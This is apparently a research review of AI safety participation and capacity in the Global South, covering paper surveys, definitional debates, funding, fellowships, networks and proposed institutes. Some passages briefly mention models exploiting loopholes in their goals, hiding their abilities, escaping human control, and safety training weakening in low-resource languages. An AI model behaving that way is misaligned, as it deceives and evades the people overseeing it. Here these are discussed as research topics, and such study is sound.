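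A model can pass every frontier safety test and still cause harm once a government or company starts using it. Orembo, who helps develop Kenya's AI policy, argues that many safety rules assume working courts, effective regulators, reliable electricity and a strong press. For example, a published safety report protects people only if someone can act on its findings.

Some harms belong in both of Orembo's categories. A United Nations scientific panel found cases of AI translating "antibiotics" as "insecticides". The mistranslation is a fault in the model, but it becomes dangerous when a clinic relies on it and nobody can check it. Better language tests would catch this fault, but a right to appeal against a welfare decision can come only from better institutions.

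Part of the dispute is over who controls the tests. *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* points out that Kenya contributed tasks to an international test of AI agents, but the organisers scored them with methods designed elsewhere. It argues that African evaluators should help design the tests, because otherwise they cannot decide what counts as harm or acceptable performance.

Giving African governments more say would not necessarily put Segun and Orembo's concerns first. *Intelligent Cause Prioritisation?* (2026) examined African AI strategies and public statements. South Africa, Kenya and Morocco gave relatively more weight to governance, while Ethiopia, Zambia, Côte d'Ivoire and Senegal focused much more on adoption and economic growth. Governments paid little attention to frontier risks, but they also paid little to the erosion of democracy or dependence on foreign technology. A government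 may want to use AI for surveillance that its own citizens fear, so including governments does not guarantee that the people affected have a say. Similarly, a researcher in Nairobi does not necessarily represent the views of a farmer in northern Kenya.

### What safety papers leave out

Silva and co-author Serena Oduro examine whose harm the field considers, drawing on the writer Sylvia Wynter's argument that modern Western thought treats one kind of person as standing for all humanity. Of the 2,182 safety papers they identified at ten conferences, eight mention race, six only in passing, and none name Black or African-diaspora communities. About 11% of the safety papers mention any harm to people or social groups, compared with 78% of ethics papers.

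This result is partly due to how Silva and Oduro defined safety. They told their language models to class research on social bias in language models as ethics, unless a paper treated the bias mainly as a frontier safety problem. The 2,182 papers would therefore exclude a typical paper on racism in a chatbot. Silva and Oduro acknowledge this and chose the narrow definition because it resembles the one that leading developers use.

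As a check, they looked at the words authors used in all 254 papers on race, whether classed as safety or ethics. Only three described racial harm in safety terms. Some of the others studied harm caused by safety measures. For example, filters for toxic language worked badly for speakers of African American English, but the researchers who studied this published their work as ethics. The check avoids some of the circularity, though its result may mainly reflect the separation between the two research communities.

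Even among ethics papers, only 77 of 4,226 (1.8%) name Black communities. At that rate, about 40 of the safety papers would have named them, but none did, and chance cannot explain the difference. However, Silva and Oduro read only titles and abstracts, so they would have missed papers that discuss race only in the main text.

The study measures what papers are about and has no data on where authors work. A Nigerian team's paper on interpretability would probably count as a safety paper that doesn't mention race, while an American team's paper on racism would count as a paper on race. The results are evidence that the field is narrow, but they don't show that more African authors would broaden it.

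### The case that location matters little

Much alignment research applies everywhere. Ireri and colleagues argue for African tests but conclude that Africa has no misalignment risks of its own. Developers around the world train models with the same mathematics and similar designs. If a model learns to exploit a loophole in its goal instead of doing what its makers intended, it will do so "whether deployed in Lagos or London", and a fix developed in London will also work in Lagos.

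The AfriGuard results give this view some support. The safest model in African languages was a general commercial model from an American company, well ahead of models adapted for the continent. Improving the best models may protect African users more than a separate field of African safety research would.

Ireri and colleagues reply that universal faults can stay hidden until a model is used in unfamiliar conditions. A model may appear to have learned the right goal because every test resembled its training. Unfamiliar languages, sparse data or unreliable infrastructure could reveal that it had learned a different one, so tests in Africa could uncover faults that matter to everyone. This is plausible, but they give no example of a dangerous fault that researchers found first in Africa.

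Not all users have the best model, either. The AfriGuard gap was widest among small models with public weights, which a clinic or start-up can run without paying for each request. Azime and colleagues built a safety filter for African languages that performed about as well as models up to 30 times its size. A company whose model already scores 97 has little reason to build such a filter.

### Influence over frontier models

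A second objection is that researchers have the most influence near the companies and governments that control frontier models. A safety researcher inside a leading company can test a model for faults before its release and argue for changes. Someone in Accra might find the same faults months later, without access to the model's internals or a contact at the company. If the aim is to prevent a catastrophe, moving a talented researcher from Accra to San Francisco could do more good than funding them at home.

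Abungu, Malonza and Adan (2023), in *Can Apparent Bystanders Distinctively Shape an Outcome?*, challenge the assumption that Global South countries can play only a marginal part in preventing an AI catastrophe. They give four reasons:

- Some of these countries could host the supercomputers or data centres that train highly capable models. India had built 18 supercomputers under a national programme, four of them on a list of the world's 500 most powerful.
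- Companies may rely on workers there to rate models' answers during training, which would give governments a chance to regulate part of the process.
- Developers there can modify powerful models that others have released publicly, and could make them dangerous.
- Their governments help to write international rules and decide how well those rules work.

Abungu and colleagues support the last point with two historical examples. Developing countries influenced climate negotiations by arguing that a rapid move away from fossil fuels would hold back their growth, and patent negotiations by arguing that public health should come first. They might resist limits on highly capable AI in the same way if they came to see it as essential for development.

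The argument is strongest for India, Singapore and Brazil, which the paper names, and weaker for most of Africa, which has few large data centres. The first three reasons also depend on how companies continue to build and release AI. By contrast, international rules depend on countries' votes as well as computing power, and Africa's 54 countries make up more than a quarter of the United Nations' members.

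Abungu and colleagues write mainly about governments, so their argument doesn't show that more technical researchers must work in the Global South. But governments need people who can advise them. Orembo notes that countries unable to test imported AI systems have to rely on evidence from elsewhere. An expert who has moved to San Francisco can still write to a ministry in Accra, but is less likely to be present when officials draft a law.

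### Would a broader definition weaken the field?

The objection to broadening the definition is that it could divert money and attention from catastrophic risks. Few people work on preventing AI from killing very large numbers of people or escaping human control. If "AI safety" also covers credit scoring, job losses and electronic waste, a funder could spend its whole safety budget without paying for any work on catastrophic risks. Lawyers, economists and labour researchers already study many of the other problems, while few specialists know how to test whether a model is hiding its abilities. A term that covers every harm from AI would also make it harder to tell whether catastrophic risk was getting enough attention.

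Some well-known researchers explicitly rank the risks of AI. Silva and Oduro quote Max Tegmark, a co-founder of the Future of Life Institute, as saying in 2023 that all other issues would stop mattering if humanity went extinct. The computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton said that AI replacing humans as the most intelligent beings was a more serious threat than bias and discrimination. On this view, a small chance of extinction can outweigh many certain but limited harms.

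Silva and Oduro respond that what counts as catastrophic depends on who defines it. A narrow definition also doesn't guarantee much work on catastrophe. In their data, only 28 of the 2,182 safety papers (1.3%) were mainly about control, deception by AI, tests of dangerous abilities or biological risk. That count understates the work on preventing disasters, because research on interpretability and alignment training may also help, and some of the most relevant work never appears at these conferences.

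Some work on African languages is relevant even under the narrowest definition of safety. *Emerging Practices for Multilingual Evaluations for CBRN and Advanced Cyber Risks* (2026), from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for companies that build frontier models, warns that safety training can weaken in lower-resource languages. It covers chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons as well as cyberattacks. A weakness in one language can endanger people who don't speak it. The work that Ireri and colleagues propose, which sets a threshold of thousands of casualties, doesn't require a broader definition of safety either.

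The disagreement is therefore over harms such as unfair credit scoring, which are serious but don't threaten mass casualties. Harding and Kirk-Giannini's broad definition would include them, and Orembo considers them existential for people who lose their livelihoods. Orembo also calls the dangers of frontier models legitimate and worth serious attention, so the proposal is to add to the agenda rather than replace it. That depends on whether there is new funding for the new topics.

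Some people worry that a broader AI safety agenda crowds out work on catastrophic risk, while others worry about the reverse. *Epistemic Exclusion of the Hausa Language in AI Safety*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, discusses the concern that a focus on existential risk can make poverty, education and health in Africa seem less urgent. Neither side appears to have measured the effect. Several government AI safety institutes have become "security" institutes, and comparing their projects and budgets before and after the change would show whether a narrower remit leads to more work on catastrophic risk.

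## What has been done to widen participation, and what has it achieved?

Since about 2022, groups in Africa, Latin America and India have set up fellowships, courses, research hubs and networks for AI safety. They have trained hundreds of people and produced some papers. Very few of these groups have reported how many participants found jobs in the field, and none appears to have published how many stayed in the region. Several organisations have called for an African AI safety institute, but no African government seems to have opened one.

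### Training and research in Africa

The ILINA Program, based in Nairobi, has run a seminar and a paid research fellowship for African students and recent graduates since 2022. Its early fellows could work on animal welfare or pandemics as well as AI. The 2026 fellowship covers AI and global catastrophic risk, with separate governance and technical tracks, according to the advertisement *Junior Research Fellowship*. *ILINA 5.0. JRF Areas of Interest (Governance Track)* includes the topic of how African policymakers could use test results and local data to write AI policy.

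Most of ILINA's known funding is philanthropic. Open Philanthropy recommended $294,000 for Cecil Abungu, who coordinates ILINA, to organise a research fellowship for students from English-speaking Africa. In 2024 ILINA paid each fellow $3,500 for about three months of part-time research. It now wants to pay $12,000, closer to what similar fellowships elsewhere offer. Its Manifund appeal, *ILINA Junior Research Fellowship*, is still $79,950 short of its goal, enough for six of the larger stipends.

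The African Hub on AI Safety, Peace and Security opened at the University of Cape Town on 28 September 2025 (Julius, 2025, *UCT leads global conversation on AI safety*). The university runs it with the Global Center on AI Governance. It is the twelfth laboratory in AI4D, a programme funded by Canada's IDRC and Britain's foreign ministry, and the first of them to specialise in policy and governance, according to IDRC's *AI4D expands to address safety, peace, security and social impact of AI*. The funders have promised a multi-year grant, but neither the Hub nor the Center has published the amount.

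In one of the Hub's current projects, researchers and community organisations are compiling a register of harms that AI causes to women and girls. The Hub also plans training for diplomats, an honours course in AI safety, and tools to detect disinformation in African languages.

AI Safety South Africa, a non-profit in Cape Town, focuses on people entering the field. In 2025 it offered 12-week courses on alignment and governance, online and in four cities. Two of its earlier courses had more than 100 participants each. It has received $117,000 from Open Philanthropy for general support and $134,000 from Britain's AI Security Institute for research on testing methods.

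It also ran the Cape Town fellowship that ended in April 2026. Manifund puts the cost at about $20,500 per fellow. Ten weeks at MATS cost about $30,000 per fellow in living allowance and computing, not counting housing, meals and travel. The comparison slightly favours Cape Town, because only 2% of its budget went on computing and an American company, Lambda, also supplied GPU time. The organisers had money for six fellows when they advertised and eventually took ten, some of them from richer countries.

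Smaller groups have started elsewhere. *Building AI safety capacity in Zambia through community* describes a first public meetup in Lusaka in June 2026. ASH Nigeria, led by a team of six, hopes to become the first node of a pan-African network. Both efforts are at an early stage and have no research results yet.

The Deep Learning Indaba conference contributes less directly, by bringing together students and researchers in AI generally, some of whom may later work on safety. At a February 2026 discussion recorded in Digital Watch's *Toward Collective Action* (2026), Jonathan Shock, who co-leads the Cape Town hub, named the Indaba and the language network Masakhane as successful African collaborations. Nobody appears to have traced how many Indaba participants went on to publish safety research.

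Masakhane shows how a general AI community can lead to safety work. Most of the team behind the AfriGuard safety test belonged to this network. The test needed skills in translation, annotation and language modelling, which Masakhane's members had developed for other purposes.

### Latin America and India

Latin America's two best-known training programmes, Condor Camp in Brazil and the AI Futures Fellowship in Mexico City, have closed, according to *Latin America in search of its stake in AI safety*, a survey of the region by a Brazilian researcher. Lack of initial funding does not explain Condor Camp's closure, since Open Philanthropy recommended grants of $301,197 and $652,465 for it. Together, these exceed the roughly $800,000 that the survey estimates Open Philanthropy spent on safety training and community building in the whole region.

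The largest remaining community is the Buenos Aires AI Safety Hub (BAISH), which has around 200 members. They take courses together, rewrite the code of recent safety papers to learn how the methods work, and enter research competitions. A six-month scholarship pairs students with researchers at the University of Buenos Aires. Good Ventures' *AI Safety Argentina* (2025) records a $77,000 grant for the scholarship. Three of the hub's other backers gave $48,000 between them, according to Manifund's *Help the Argentinian AI safety community grow*.

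The regional survey found no university laboratory in Latin America with permanent staff and computing power for technical safety research. But BAISH lists a sister project, FAIR, as a safety research organisation at the University of Buenos Aires. Both can be true if FAIR relies on short-term grants and time that researchers borrow from other work.

India has established institutions that work on AI safety, including the Centre for Responsible AI at the Indian Institute of Technology Madras and Digital Futures Lab, a research organisation. In 2026, the research organisation Apart ran a hackathon for the Global South in which teams had 48 hours to write a short research report. Two of its 17 sites were in India. *Running the Bogotá hub of Apart's Global South AI Safety*, an account by one of the local organisers, lists the results by city, and the table groups them by region.

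| Region | Sites | Reports from those sites | Reports in the top 20% | Share in the top 20% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Latin America | 7 | 45 | 14 | 31% |
| India | 2 | 35 | 4 | 11% |
| Africa | 5 | 32 | 6 | 19% |
| Vietnam | 3 | 17 | 6 | 35% |

Teams submitted 216 reports, many by people working elsewhere. African teams did about as well as the average entry. India's low share of good reports and Latin America's high one could be partly due to chance, since three more good reports from India would have brought it up to the average. The prizes can't be used to compare quality across regions because the organisers reserved a fixed number for each.

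The competition was cheap to run. Its Bogotá site cost about $3,430 for 33 people, or $104 each, not counting the organisers' unpaid time or the central costs that Apart covered. The site had 179 applicants for around 40 places.

### Networks

Fifteen organisations launched the Global South Network for Trustworthy AI at the India AI Impact Summit on 20 February 2026. The five founders were Digital Futures Lab, the Madras centre, the Global Center on AI Governance, the Brazilian institute ITS Rio, and International Innovation Corps. Masakhane's African Languages Hub is also a member.

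Digital Watch's *Towards a Safer South Launching the Global South AI Safety Research Network* (2026) records the five projects that members planned for the first year:

- tests of AI models in several languages;
- a classification of harms to women, for use in reporting incidents;
- guidelines for governments that buy AI systems;
- better evaluation methods, including ways to study effects on jobs;
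- an assessment of whether AI tools meet the needs of doctors and other health workers.

The guidelines could matter even in countries that cannot regulate AI companies, because a health ministry can refuse to buy a system that has not passed a test in local languages. The network may also help monitor whether leading AI companies keep the promise they made at the same summit to share data on how people use their models and to develop multilingual tests.

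Ten months after the launch, the network does not appear to have published a budget or results from these projects. Balaraman Ravindran, who heads the Madras centre, warned at the launch that several AI safety networks were starting at once, including others in Africa and China, and asked them to coordinate. Many of the same people sit on the networks' panels and committees, so a new network could divide the time of a small group of experts without adding researchers.

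### Public institutions

Kenya belongs to the international network of AI safety institutes, through which governments compare methods and run joint tests. At the February launch, Kenya's technology envoy, Philip Thigo, described the country as the only member from the Global South. That is true only if Singapore, which has its own institute, is not counted as part of the Global South. Kenya is the only African member, and no Latin American government is a member or an observer.

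Membership gives Kenya a place in the discussions but not a laboratory. Segun and colleagues found that no African country hosts an AI safety institute. They propose a continental institute and a yearly safety and security forum at African Union level. In September 2025, Research ICT Africa's *African perspectives are missing from AI safety* reported similar calls for a regional task force under the African AI Council. The Cape Town hub opened later that month and fills some of the research gap, but it is a university project with no official power to test products or demand information from companies.

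Rwanda made the most concrete offer in September 2026, when its prime minister, Justin Nsengiyumva, told a United Nations meeting that the country's National AI Agency was ready to host shared AI testing for the region. According to KT Press, he said most states could not assess a frontier model and would not be able to for years, so "inclusion without capacity is ceremonial". The report mentions no budget, opening date, partner government or agreement with an AI company on access to its models.

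Latin America has no operating government institute either. At the Paris AI summit, Brazil announced plans for one focused on environmental uses. Separately, ITS Rio and CEBRI, another Brazilian research centre, have designed an advisory institute for a country that uses frontier models but does not build them. Their proposal has no legal mandate or budget.

| Effort | Status in late 2026 | Known funding | Results reported |
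|---|---|---|---|
| ILINA Program | Active | $294,000 grant to its coordinator | Papers, but no job figures |
| African Hub, Cape Town | Active | Canada and Britain, amount not stated | Mainly targets |
| AI Safety South Africa | Active | At least $251,000, plus fellowship funding | Research posters and some career examples |
| Condor Camp, Brazil | Closed | $953,662 in two grants | 4% of alumni in safety positions |
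| Buenos Aires AI Safety Hub | Active | At least $48,000, plus $77,000 for scholarships | Papers, but no job figures |
| Global South Network for Trustworthy AI | Active | No figure found | Plans for five projects |
| African AI safety institute | Proposed | None found | – |
| Shared testing in Rwanda | Offered | None found | – |
| Brazilian safety institute | Announced or proposed | None found | – |

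### Papers and citations

ILINA's work includes two papers discussed earlier. Abungu co-wrote the 2023 paper on how Global South countries could influence the course of AI. Gathoni Ireri, a junior research scholar in the programme, is the lead author of the paper on Africa-centred safety tests.

Members of the Buenos Aires hub have published on some of the field's central problems, such as debate between AI systems and whether a model's written reasoning reveals what it is doing. Much of this work began in weekend competitions and appeared as preprints or at workshops, which are less selective than the main conferences. Some had co-authors abroad. AI Safety South Africa's director was lead author of a workshop paper at NeurIPS 2025, and people the group advised have had papers accepted at NeurIPS and AAAI, another large conference.

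Researchers at the Federal University of Goiás in Brazil developed MiJaBench, one of the region's more substantial technical projects, outside these programmes. It tests AI models in English and Portuguese with harmful prompts about different minority groups. It found that a model's refusal rate could change sharply depending on which group the prompt targeted. Like AfriGuard, it came from a team with wider experience of language technology.

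The University of Cape Town's *Impact & Outcomes* lists at least six publications, training for more than 20 researchers from at least seven countries, and influence on policy in at least two African countries for the Cape Town hub. It doesn't describe any of these as achieved, so they are best read as targets. In its annual review of AI4D, the FCDO, Britain's foreign ministry, gave the programme an A+ but described the period as "primarily a programme building year". The score reflects progress in setting up projects more than research findings.

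The Global Center on AI Governance is unusual in reporting citations. It lists more than 45 publications between March 2025 and February 2026, mostly on governance and human rights, and says 97 independent sources cited its work or its index of responsible AI. Those sources include government and company documents as well as academic papers. The count shows that people use the Center's work, but it can't be compared with the citation counts of the Almanac's top-cited articles.

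Even if these programmes succeeded completely, the country rankings would barely change at first. Japan, tenth in the Almanac, averaged about 155 safety articles a year. Six publications from Cape Town would not bring South Africa near that level, and ETO's classifier might exclude some of them as policy research. The Hub, the Cape Town fellowship and the hackathon all began after the period the Almanac covers.

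### Jobs and retention

The best job figures come from Manifund's *AI Safety Camp South Africa Condor Camp*, which reports on alumni of three earlier Condor Camps for Brazilian students. About 4% held positions in AI safety, including part-time and temporary roles, and 23% had done some safety research. Among participants, 82% thought they would have been unlikely to achieve similar results without the camp.

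That 4% can't fairly be compared with the 80% of MATS alumni who work in safety or security, because Condor Camp introduced undergraduates to the subject over a few weeks, whereas MATS picks people who can already do research. The figure is still a reason not to use attendance to predict how many researchers a programme will produce.

After the later camp in South Africa, six of its 24 participants helped to start safety groups at the universities of the Witwatersrand and Stellenbosch, and two worked on tests for Britain's AI Security Institute through the Cape Town group. Surveys before and after the camp suggest that training can replace one obstacle with another. Manifund reports that the number of participants worried about their lack of knowledge fell from 15 to 8, while the number worried about funding rose from 5 to 10.

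Evidence from the other programmes is thinner:

- AI Safety South Africa says its director helped at least ten people make major career decisions. The examples include a MATS fellow and a software engineer at BlueDot Impact, which runs online safety courses.
- ILINA says that former participants have joined leading fellowships and governance organisations, without giving numbers.
- In Bogotá, 14 of the 16 people who answered a survey said they were trying to move into AI safety. The survey missed about half of those who attended, and it recorded intentions straight after an exciting weekend. The organiser advises treating the result with caution.
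- The Global Center on AI Governance reports more than 1,000 registrations for a free online course, five times as many as it had planned for. It gives no completion rate.

None of these sources reports how many people stayed in their region. Ireri is one person who did, since Tech Policy Press' *Gathoni Ireri* lists a research post at the University of Cape Town alongside the one at ILINA.

Programmes could easily find out more by recording where alumni live and work after two and five years. They could also follow applicants who narrowly missed a place, to learn whether the training itself helped alumni find safety jobs. The Cape Town fellowship rejected almost all its applicants, and some of them must have been nearly as strong as those it accepted. If they found safety jobs as often as the fellows did, the fellowship would have mostly selected people who were already likely to get such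 jobs.

### Training people who may leave

Training is quick to start and can be very cheap, as it was in Bogotá. It also helps trainees whatever happens to the local field. If the aim is to reduce the risk from AI as fast as possible, a Kenyan researcher joining a safety team in London counts as a success.

The same move to Britain does little to change where research comes from, because the researcher's papers would count as British. Argentina's programme openly aims to place people "locally or abroad", and the regional survey concludes that training in Latin America mostly sends people out of the region.

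Emigrants can still help from a distance. A Colombian engineer at OpenAI gave the closing talk in Bogotá, and three Colombian or Colombia-linked mentors advised teams online from Europe. But technical teams told the organiser they needed more in-person help. Programmes might keep more people by offering a paid year at a local university after the fellowship, though none has tested this.

### Building local institutions

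A laboratory or institute gives trained people somewhere to work. It can keep data, equipment and experience when people leave, and its senior staff can supervise students for years. According to the survey of Latin America, the weekend projects in Buenos Aires never develop into a research programme without a laboratory or institute. An official institute could also represent its country in joint tests with other governments.

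But an institution costs much more than a course and takes years to produce results. If it hires from a small pool, it may just move experts out of universities and existing groups. It can also be fragile if it depends on a few funders. The Cape Town hub relies on two foreign governments, while many Latin American programmes have relied on one American philanthropy. When the cryptocurrency exchange FTX collapsed, the loss of its founders' donations led groups across Latin America to cancel outreach. Heavy foreign funding can also make universities wary of appearing to serve somebody else's agenda.

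A regional institute would let countries share the cost, but their governments would have to agree on where to put it and who controls it. At the February discussion, Thigo urged African countries to "stop competing" over AI infrastructure. The response to Rwanda's offer will show whether its neighbours are willing to send staff and money to Kigali.

### Sharing computing power and model access

Shared computers can serve many researchers at once, and they stay in place when a researcher emigrates. Demand for them is clear. For *Closing the AI Assurance Divide*, Dias interviewed 20 people who assess AI systems in Asia, Latin America and Africa, and many called the lack of computing power a major obstacle. Testing a company's closed model can cost thousands of dollars. The organisers in Bogotá had no computing credits to give out, so participants paid their own GPU bills.

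The African Compute Initiative, now being set up in Cape Town, is the main attempt to meet the need for computing power in Africa. It is too new to have measurable effects on research.

Building a good test takes time and labour that more computing power does little to reduce. Dias describes how evaluators adapted a standard bias test for India because the original left out caste discrimination. Before running any experiments, they checked the questions by hand, paid people to judge whether each one made sense locally, translated them into seven languages, had the translations verified, and designed new measures.

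To test unreleased models, as Britain's institute does, a centre in Rwanda would also need the developers' consent. African governments may be more likely to get it if they negotiate together, because companies want their markets but have little reason to make separate arrangements with 54 countries.

### Moving conferences

Holding a conference in the region makes it easier for local researchers to attend and to meet foreign ones. The Delhi summit gave the Global South Network's founders, funders and government contacts a place to meet. The evidence that regional conferences increase research output is weaker, since the ICLR meeting in Kigali had no obvious lasting effect on authorship.

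Local events linked to an international one may be better value. The hackathon reached 17 cities at once, and participants left with a written report as well as new contacts. Its weakness is in sustaining the work afterwards. The Bogotá organiser, who ran the event in spare hours around a full-time job, concluded that the main constraint was the lack of anyone paid to keep the group working after the event, rather than talent or money for the weekend.
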